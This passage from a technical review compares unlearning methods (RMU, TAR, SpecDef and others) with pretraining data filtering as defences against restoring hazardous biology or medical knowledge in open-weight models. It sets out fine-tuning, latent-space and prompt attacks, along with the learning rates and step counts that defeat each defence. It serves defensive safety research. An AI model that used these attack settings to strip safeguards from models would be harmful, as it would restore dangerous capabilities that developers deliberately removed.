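TAR held up well at the smallest learning rate, where the model started at 29.0% and regained almost nothing in 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% after 126 steps, and at the two highest rates it did so after 66. The original model needed fewer steps, but gradient difference, which has no protection against fine-tuning, lasted about as long as TAR, though its figure of 223 steps varied widely between runs. SAM added at most 17 steps to NPO at the higher rates. At the pace of the fine-tuning attack by O'Brien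 and colleagues, 66 steps would take about seven minutes on two processors.

The team that ran these tests was promoting SpecDef, so it had a reason to show that older methods fail. But its lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work that introduced RepNoise, and RepNoise passed 60% in 40 steps or fewer, on average, at every rate above the smallest. The step counts slightly overstate the defences' strength because the 60% target is above the original model's score.

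### Why the claims and the tests differ

The learning rate accounts for much of the difference. Flattening the loss surface around the released weights, as SAM does, slows an attacker who takes small steps. But a flat surface also lets the attacker take larger steps without overshooting, which is why *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* argues that simple flattening is unlikely to work. Methods like TAR may fail because large steps carry the weights beyond the changes simulated in training.

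A defence can fail abruptly as the learning rate increases. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Llama-2-7B defended with RepNoise gave harmful answers 9.6% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful instructions at a learning rate of 50 millionths, and 54.5% of the time at 100 millionths. Testing only up to the lower rate would have made the defence look successful. The gradient-sealing tests on WMDP used a single rate of 4 millionths. On TOFU, Li, Wang and colleagues chose a rate for each model by testing it without any defence, then used that rate against every method. A real attacker would choose the rate that works best against the defended model.

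The number of steps also matters. The same paper on immunization varied the number of epochs, or full passes through the attacker's data.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

The three defences seem very different after 5 epochs but are almost equal after 100. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. These scores measure willingness to give harmful answers, so they are only indirect evidence about unlearned knowledge. However, the Llama-3.1-8B tests showed the same failure with WMDP knowledge.

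Results also depend on what data the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues attacked a three-billion-weight model that had unlearned some of the TOFU authors through RMU. Its extraction strength rose from 0.054 to 0.123 after fine-tuning on retain data, but to 0.755 when the attacker added the forget set. With pruning instead of RMU, the second attack raised extraction strength only from 0.068 to 0.147, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reason for expecting pruning to protect the model is weaker when the attacker has forget data. Testing with only retain data therefore gives little evidence of how a method would hold up against an attacker who can find text on the subject.

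A defence's success can also depend on the defender's data. Li, Wang and colleagues tried to stop Qwen3.5-9B from learning about authors it had never seen. When the defender trained on exactly the text that the attacker later used, extraction strength after five epochs was 45% with gradient sealing, compared with 91% with no defence. When the defender had only other facts about the same authors, extraction strength with gradient sealing was 93%, and no method they tested beat having no defence. Smaller models showed some benefit in this harder case, but a developer can't know which documents an attacker will choose.

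The conflicting results for RMU may be due to the form of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on documents at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ left Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy at 34.8% after 125 updates, while fine-tuning on questions at 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised Llama-3.1-8B's above 60% in 40 steps. The models differ, so the comparison is loose. Training on questions may also improve a model's test-taking, an effect that Deeb and Roger's control corrected for. But an attacker can use whichever form of data works best.

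The last difference is what counts as success. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* counts an attack as a failure if it doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. This is reasonable if every attack breaks the model, because the attacker ends up with nothing useful, but it is misleading if the model was already broken when the developer released it.

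In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied the same relearning attack to eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy each regained on WMDP. The five that had unlearned and still worked on general text, including those unlearned with RMU and NPO, regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. Three that had collapsed on general text, including those unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, regained at most 1.2 points. Judged by recovery alone, the collapsed models would look the most secure, so Ataee and Triantafillou also measure changes on unrelated text to distinguish resistance from collapse.

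### Has anything done better since?

The defences from 2026 have not overturned the judgement of Casper and colleagues. BECON's WMDP test used at most 60 examples, gradient sealing was tested against 150 updates at one small learning rate, and pruning was tested on WMDP only against fine-tuning on retain data. The minor-component defence of Xiao and colleagues held up well, but against fewer than 200 training questions. The inventors of each defence ran these tests themselves. The Llama-3.1-8B results suggest that fewer than several hundred steps can undo unlearning, since nearly every method in the table above failed in under 130 steps once the learning rate reached 5 × 10⁻⁶.

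SpecDef has the strongest result, because it broke the attacked model at every learning rate tried. At high settings, it also withstood three more advanced training algorithms that adapt to curvature and that easily undid earlier defences. But a moderate increase in curvature can help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training until the steps become unstable. On a model with 20 billion weights, the attacker reached the target score in about 16 steps with α = 1,000, compared with 580 for the undefended model at the same learning rate. At least one of those runs also damaged the model's general ability.

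*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* then proves that even a high setting fails against a well-informed attacker. If M is the largest stretch in the defended model, an attacker can reduce it to its k-th root by making the model about k times larger, without changing what the model does. If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling reduces it to 10. The defender can raise M again, but squaring it to 100 million only doubles the enlargement the attacker needs. In an experiment on one defended layer of Llama-3.1-8B, biology accuracy recovered within a few steps, but only once the attacker had added enough layers.

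The paper argues that, under standard assumptions about how neural networks are built, the same limit applies to any defence that works by making harmful training converge slowly. It concludes that secure methods will have to work in some other way. The paper distinguishes accidental misuse from deliberate attack, and a slowdown can still protect against a customer who restores dangerous knowledge unintentionally, or an attacker with little skill.

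It is also uncertain how much protection even a large number of steps would give. Casper and colleagues note that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether the difficulty of finding training data would stop an attacker. They also found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They leave open whether longer tamper-resistance training, or training that starts during pretraining, would work better. The second option is not possible for a model that is already trained.

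## How pretraining data are filtered, and what filtering misses

Filtering happens before the model has learned anything, so a good filter leaves no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to expose. To replace filtering, unlearning would have to match the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. These models scored near chance on cloze questions, lost less than two points on MMLU, and withstood far more fine-tuning than models protected by circuit breaking. But a filter has to find the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents, and it makes mistakes.

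### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started from the biology forget set published with WMDP, which contains 24,453 scientific papers. They had a large language model read 15,231 of these and list technical terms that rarely appear in general text. The model then checked whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. The team combined forget set papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the forget set papers. This left 6,178 terms.

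The pipeline keeps any document that contains fewer than two of the terms. This step takes almost no compute and needs no graphics processors. A classifier with 395 million weights then reads the remaining documents in chunks and estimates how likely each chunk is to contain hazardous biology. The pipeline deletes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a low threshold that strongly favors deletion.

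The classifier learned from about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. A classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. The team also added web pages that another model had labelled.

Pretraining had two stages. The main stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and a final "annealing" stage used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and instructions. The stricter filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of documents (about 35 million) in the main stage and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The looser filter works the same way in the main stage but uses the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 4.96%. The team replaced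 the deleted text so that every model trained on the same amount.

The most compute-intensive version of the filter, which uses the classifier in both stages, added 0.83% to the computation for training. Preparation, mainly generating and labelling examples, accounted for about 70% of that. Scanning the corpus took about 0.25% of the training computation. Preparation and scanning don't need more computation when the model is larger, so the percentage should fall for larger models trained on the same text.

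The table compares all four combinations. Chance on the cloze test is about 25%.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in annealing stage | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 25.2% | 43.2% |

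The two models that lost the most on MMLU were those whose annealing data the team had filtered by keyword alone. That filter also deletes the most scientific text. The gaps are small, so they are weak evidence for preferring one combination over another. All four combinations brought the cloze score close to chance, and none damaged general knowledge much.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text, because a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents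 were medical.

To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One language model described each feature and another judged which descriptions were medical, which left 600 features. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four standard deviations above their mean. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one medical feature. In the phrase "insert the catheter", all three words are labelled medical.

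Running this procedure on a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled 8.2 million tokens with it and trained a much smaller classifier on the result. The classifier combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, since only the surrounding text shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing. They measured it by its F1 score,

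F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are medical and recall is the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. It reached 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for the off-the-shelf model that O'Brien and colleagues adapted for their own classifier.

Pretraining can then treat flagged tokens in two ways. Loss masking changes the training loss to

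L = average over tokens of m × (−log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and m is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context but never trains to predict them. Replacement also swaps each flagged token for a placeholder. Take the sentence "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin before the ship sailed for Lisbon", with "prescribed amoxicillin" flagged. Under masking, the model sees both words when it predicts "Lisbon", so it may pick up something about them. Under replacement it sees only placeholders, which makes the sentence less coherent.

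Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Their headline result is that replacement caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text at the largest size, compared with about 30 for document filtering. They define it as

slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_baseline

where C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_baseline is the compute with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. In other words, the filtered model was about as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The exact number is uncertain. The team increased the training data in step with model size, so the smallest model probably used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest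 one they trained.

The slowdown also does not measure how hard the knowledge is to restore. An attacker starts with a model already trained on English and biology, which makes medicine much quicker to learn. *DETER* (2026), which also tests on medicine, reports that a filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the loss of an unfiltered one.

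The filtered models also showed little medical knowledge on other tests. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Replacement also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. That model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

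### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Both research teams used models far smaller than commercial ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does not give the size of the models.

The team tried six methods of scoring documents, from matching a list of dangerous names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a written set of rules. One method trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Asking Sonnet worked best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the entire corpus. For the main scan, the team used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

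They also tested a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text, although the filter was meant to lower that score. This is probably because the team calculated the F1 scores on synthetic documents, which language models had written in answer to benchmark questions, and real web pages look different. A high F1 score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work in pretraining.

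Filtering with the small model alone reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Chen, Tucker and colleagues report. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose or natural science at that threshold, but results in mathematics were noisy across thresholds. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment had little room to show a larger effect. Two-thirds of the margin remained after filtering, compared with 50% to 65% for the filters of O'Brien and colleagues on the robust multiple-choice questions. Those filters did much better on the cloze test, but the Anthropic experiment had no similar test.

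### Missed text and wrongly deleted text

In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of those containing hazardous biology, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The harmless test documents were mostly biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged, so these figures do not show how it performs on ordinary text. The team did not measure errors in the training corpus itself because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

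A hand-checked sample of the deleted documents included obvious mistakes, even after the classifier's review. The filter had removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a French translation exercise and a question about protecting software from copying. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain its mistakes on translations.

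Missed text can matter more than its volume suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English text. They also randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how errors affect filtering. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less damage. To compensate, they lowered the classifier's threshold so that it flags far more text. Large models can then relearn the lost harmless knowledge from the remaining text, but their other abilities suffered more as the filter removed more text.

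Flagging errors do more harm when a developer both filters out flagged text and trains the model to do badly on it, as *DETER* proposes. A harmless document flagged by mistake is then missing from pretraining, and the model may also learn to do badly on similar text.

The loss in adjacent subjects comes from the same imprecision. Rathi and Radford saw a slight drop in biology after token filtering but none in more distant subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged chemistry and biology. The developer can choose a filtering threshold that balances the harmful text missed against the useful knowledge lost. Unlearning methods offer this choice only in part, since RMU lowered introductory virology scores to about chance in two of three models.

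### Hazards that a filter cannot target

Even a perfect classifier would miss some of the text that makes a model good at a subject, because it detects only text about that subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential passages may never mention the subject. As with unlearning, a model may also infer the missing knowledge from what remains. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether such inference produces dangerous abilities in practice, how much innocuous data it would take, and how the answers change as models grow.

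Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another team that had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, developers cannot expect to filter out a tendency the way they filter out virology. Filtering also does not protect against hazardous text that a user supplies in the prompt.

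Finally, a filter removes only the kinds of text its designers thought to specify. The biology filter needed thousands of labelled papers before training began, and its designers gave the classifier documents on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep, which was sensible for a study of biology. But if tests of the finished model had revealed alarming skill at hacking, the filter would not have helped.

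### Scale and the protein models

The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with model size for both document and token filtering. They warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a classifier misses. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

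The clearest test of this question outside ordinary language comes from protein language models, which train on amino acid sequences as other models train on words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation affects a protein, and developers usually release the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They filtered the data in four ways, from removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

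In the tests, the models had to predict hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effect, and find which distant parts of a protein touch. The table shows how the loss of performance on viral proteins grew with scale. The mutation score is a rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model size | Change in mutation score | Change in contact accuracy | Compute to restore prediction of viral sequences |
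|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | Not significant | −1.6 points | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| 650 million weights | −0.068 | −1.7 points | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 billion weights | −0.124 | −2.8 points | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ |

The filtered models improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23, so the filter did almost no harm there. Most of the loss on viral proteins was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Several other families showed almost no change in mutation scores, so an average over all viruses overstates the filter's effect on most of them.

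Removing more data weakened viral sequence prediction further, but with diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, deleting 42 times as many entries increased the damage only by a factor of about 1.6.

Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered models' viral abilities almost completely by fine-tuning them on the removed sequences (last column of the table). Even the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, which they price at $47 to $79. Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences, so data scarcity offers little protection here, although O'Brien and colleagues expected good data to be scarcer than computing power. Fine-tuning also slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins.

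Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models took more fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining tokens, to regain the viral abilities, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models took less. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which by itself makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, used a single architecture, and stopped well short of the original models' training length. Their results are good evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow within the range they tested, but weaker evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

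### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford state that most leading developers already include basic filtering among their safety measures, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such documents in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of which data the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had checked the result, so outsiders can rarely judge the filters.

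The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is no more specific about dangerous knowledge. It states that Beam's developers removed duplicate text, sexual and similar material, and sensitive personal data before training, and that they plan to use detection tailored to individual harms on future training data. Its account of these steps gives no quantities or error rates and does not mention weapons.

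Developers of biological models have been more exact about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version and measured how much this lowered its scores on viral mutations. Chen, Tucker and colleagues published their classifier scores and the trade-offs between thresholds, but do not say whether Anthropic trained any released model on text filtered in this way.

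This secrecy makes it hard to compare unlearning with filtering for a particular commercial model. A developer can test a model before and after unlearning, but an outsider who wants to know what a filter achieved would need an unfiltered model of the same size, trained the same way, and developers do not normally publish one.

### Why an existing checkpoint is out of reach

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If training starts from weights θ₀ and takes T steps, the finished weights are roughly

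θ_T = θ₀ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where η is the learning rate and g_t is the gradient from the text at step t. Filtering prevents the gradients of the dangerous text from entering this sum. A developer with a finished model cannot simply subtract them, because each gradient also depends on the weights at that moment. Had the model skipped a virology paper at step 1,000, every later gradient would have been slightly different, including those from text about railways. Recomputing them all means training again.

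Filtering doesn't help much if it starts partway through training. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million weights and turned on loss masking at different points. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective by their slowdown measure. A developer who continues training a finished model on clean text is in an even worse position, because the model has already been trained on all the dangerous material.

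Adding a subject to a model is much easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could pretrain one filtered model for the public, then train the missing subject into a copy for trusted users without pretraining a second model. This works only if the developer filtered the original pretraining data.

To replace an existing model, the developer would have to repeat both the pretraining and the fine-tuning that turned the model into a product. The developer can, however, reuse the labelled documents and the classifier to assemble a forget set for unlearning or to filter the corpus for the next model.

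## Unlearning and filtering tested under the same fine-tuning

To measure how much less protection unlearning gives than filtering, an experiment has to test filtered and unlearned models against the same attacker. Three studies come close to this, but their results seem to conflict. In one, filtering withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, while in another, 0.1 million tokens were enough to undo it.

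### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which earlier benchmarking had found to be the most tamper-resistant post-training safeguard. A second set of copies combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which simulated an attacker at six layers with four attempts at each training step. The team left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to train, and because other researchers had found that it damaged fluency and held up poorly against fine-tuning. The protected copies had been trained on all the hazardous text, so this is a fair test of adding safeguards to an already trained model, although it covers circuit breaking and not RMU or NPO.

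The attacker fine-tuned each model for two epochs on the papers in the WMDP biology forget set. The WMDP questions came from these papers, so the attacker trained on much of the test's source material. Each step used 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two runs changed all the weights and two trained low-rank adapters. Adding Wikipedia text to the training data did not help the attacker.

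The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering held up more than ten times as long as circuit breaking, which implies that circuit breaking failed within roughly the first 1,000 steps. The whole attack used about 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining.

Fine-tuning on harmless text separated the two approaches just as clearly. With the same settings but only Wikipedia text, both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This result matters more than the hostile attack for a developer whose customers fine-tune on their own documents.

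Circuit breaking did better than filtering on several tests that don't change the model's weights. In a latent-space attack, the attacker alters the model's activations while it processes the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues searched for one set of alterations, at five layers, that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the benchmark. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted this attack better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did better on cloze questions, which offer no options. The researchers suspect that the attack gave the filtered models a general way to choose among options, since it failed on the cloze questions.

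Circuit breaking resisted prompt attacks better than filtering when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, but filtering did better on average when an automated search looked for a string of text that would elicit the answers.

The clearest weakness of filtering was that the models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, each easy for a layperson who could see the abstract and hard for one who could not. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The circuit-broken models still failed, because circuit breaking scrambles their processing of any text on the subject, including text in the prompt. Fine-tuning a model and then supplying the abstract defeated every defence, including the combinations.

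Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave the best overall protection. It improved resistance to worked examples and latent-space attacks, and perhaps slightly to fine-tuning. The team also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents containing false biology to the last stage of pretraining, but this failed and often raised the models' scores, possibly because the documents familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

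The fine-tuning result is the best evidence that filtering lasts longer than defences added after training, but it has two limits. The unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so it had little knowledge for the filter to keep out. The attacker also used the same learning rate for every model. Several of the defences described earlier looked strong at one rate and failed at a higher one, so a better-tuned attack might overcome filtering in fewer than the 10,000 steps it lasted here.

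### Filtering against RMU as models grow

Rathi and Radford gave their attacker a more exact target. Their subject was medicine, and the attack succeeded when

loss of the attacked model on medical papers ≤ loss of an unfiltered model of the same size

They fine-tuned on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, and kept the one that reached the target in the fewest steps. They used RMU for unlearning, with PubMed papers as the forget set and Project Gutenberg books as the retain set, and ran it for 1,000 updates, well after its effect had levelled off.

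On the largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU. Undoing loss masking of medical tokens took 3 times as many as undoing RMU, and undoing the replacement of those tokens with a placeholder took 13 times as many. RMU looked by far the strongest before the attack, with a loss on medical text more than three times that of the model trained with replacement, but most of that lead disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

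Undoing any of the safeguards took less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining computation, in larger models. The share fell fastest for RMU, so its disadvantage grew with size. If the trend continues beyond the tested range of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, the disadvantage would be greater still in commercial models, which may be hundreds of times larger.

The margin over document filtering is surprisingly small. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered by document and found a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. If a factor of 1.5 were typical, a developer who unlearned a finished model would get most of the benefit of document filtering without paying for another pretraining run. Whether this is right depends on what the attacker has recovered on reaching the target loss, which *DETER* measures more closely.

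### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves a pile of deleted text that the developer normally throws away. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi used it to train the model against the subject while pretraining was still under way. Their target was again medicine. They ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content and deleted the highest-ranking ones until these made up 20% of all tokens. Pretraining then ran as usual on the remaining text, except that after every 50 steps the model took one suppression step on the most medical of the deleted documents. Leaving out the optimiser's own rescaling, that step is

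θ ← θ − c × η × ∇L_F, with L_F = average over tokens of log p

where η is the current learning rate, p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and c sets the strength of suppression. This is gradient ascent, which is notorious for wrecking finished models. Here the 50 ordinary steps that follow repair the collateral damage, so the method needs no retain term. It adds about 2% to the computation and, with the optimiser used for the main results, about a third to the memory.

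As in Rathi and Radford's test, the attacker fine-tuned on PubMed papers until the model's loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The attacker again used the best learning rate found for each model. The table gives the number of tokens required, in millions.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
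| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became more durable as the models grew, while RMU stayed close to filtering at every size. The last row is harder to compare with the others because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression (c = 3 instead of 5) and heavier token filtering at that size to keep general performance comparable.

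All these budgets are small compared with the training of the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion tokens for this one. The attacker used 40,960 tokens per step, and the table below converts steps to tokens at that rate. The last two columns show how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions before the attack, compared with the unfiltered model. A high medical figure and a low biology figure are best.

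| Method (1.03 billion weights) | Share of pretraining tokens | Attack steps | Medical questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.0005% | 2–3 | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.0007% | 4 | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.0011% | 6 | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.010% | 51 | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Suppression made the attacker use 20 times as many fine-tuning steps and did less damage to the model's biology performance than RMU did. But that was still only 51 steps, a trivial amount of fine-tuning, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method failed within the budget they allowed.

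These tables do not test RMU as a replacement for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so the 0.15 million tokens is the combined effect of both. RMU added about 50% to what filtering achieved alone. A developer who relies on unlearning has only an unfiltered model, where an attacker just has to undo RMU to recover everything the model learned in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's ratio of 1.5 would put RMU without filtering at about 0.07 million tokens, although that ratio comes from a larger model and a different filter.

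In a side experiment on a model with 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining had ended, with a retain term to protect other abilities. This increased the fine-tuning needed by only 6% over filtering alone, whereas spreading the same objective on the same documents through pretraining increased it 13.5 times. SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and circuit breaking, applied to filtered models after pretraining, resisted fine-tuning less than RMU did. The benefit therefore seems to depend on suppressing the material during pretraining, which is no longer possible for a finished model.

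In the 521-million-weight model, suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining was slightly more durable than suppression from the start, at 16 times the durability of filtering instead of 13.5, but it hurt biology performance more. That model had also trained on filtered text from the beginning. In a test at 113 million weights, suppression without any filtering still made the attack harder, but it hurt general performance much more. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that larger models have room both to learn the subject and to accommodate the suppression. If so, starting suppression late on an unfiltered corpus would resemble ordinary unlearning.

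Another of their results suggests that the score at release is a poor guide to durability. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and the team tried letting pretraining and suppression share them. At 113 million weights, this raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when each kept its own. Sharing the averages made the model no more resistant to fine-tuning (1.62 times filtering, against 1.66), and its loss on biology papers rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. Nearly all the extra loss on medical papers disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

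### Why filtering looks durable in one study and weak in another

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering held up after fine-tuning on 0.055% as many tokens as in pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's, it failed after fine-tuning on about 0.0005%, less than a hundredth of that share. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, the smaller share would be 2.7 million tokens, or about 80 of their 10,000 fine-tuning steps.

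Most of the difference probably comes from how each study measures success. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer questions on the subject. The other two studies test whether it predicts text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model does. Prediction is easier to recover, because much of it depends on the vocabulary, phrasing and layout of scientific papers, which a model can pick up from a few dozen pages. There was also little to recover by this measure, since before any attack the filtered 1.03-billion-weight model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's.

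Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing each model on medical questions at the point where it matched the unfiltered model on medical papers. The table gives their results for models with 521 million weights. Each figure is again the increase in loss on correct answers over the unfiltered model, so zero would mean full recovery.

| Method | Tokens needed to match on papers | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, once matched |
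|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The attack succeeded by the measure under which filtering lasts 0.12 million tokens, but the filtered model then answered medical questions slightly worse than before. It had learned to write in the style of a medical paper without learning the medicine. With natural logarithms, a gap of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did.

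By contrast, RMU's loss on medical questions fell from 5.35 to 1.63 above the unfiltered model's after 160,000 tokens of fine-tuning. This is almost exactly the level that filtering produces alone. Everything RMU had added was gone, while the knowledge the filter had kept out was still missing. Comparisons of one model's loss with another's, such as Rathi and Radford's, can show filtering and RMU only 1.5 times apart even though the attacker ends up with much less after filtering.

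 This makes matched loss a poor guide to what an attacker gains, and question-answering the better one.

The subject being removed probably matters too. Medicine is common in ordinary writing, and Glarou and Jaggi's definition of it left public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy in the corpus. A model trained on that corpus already knows a lot of related material before fine-tuning. The hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed is narrower, and WMDP tests it with precise facts that a model cannot easily work out from related subjects.

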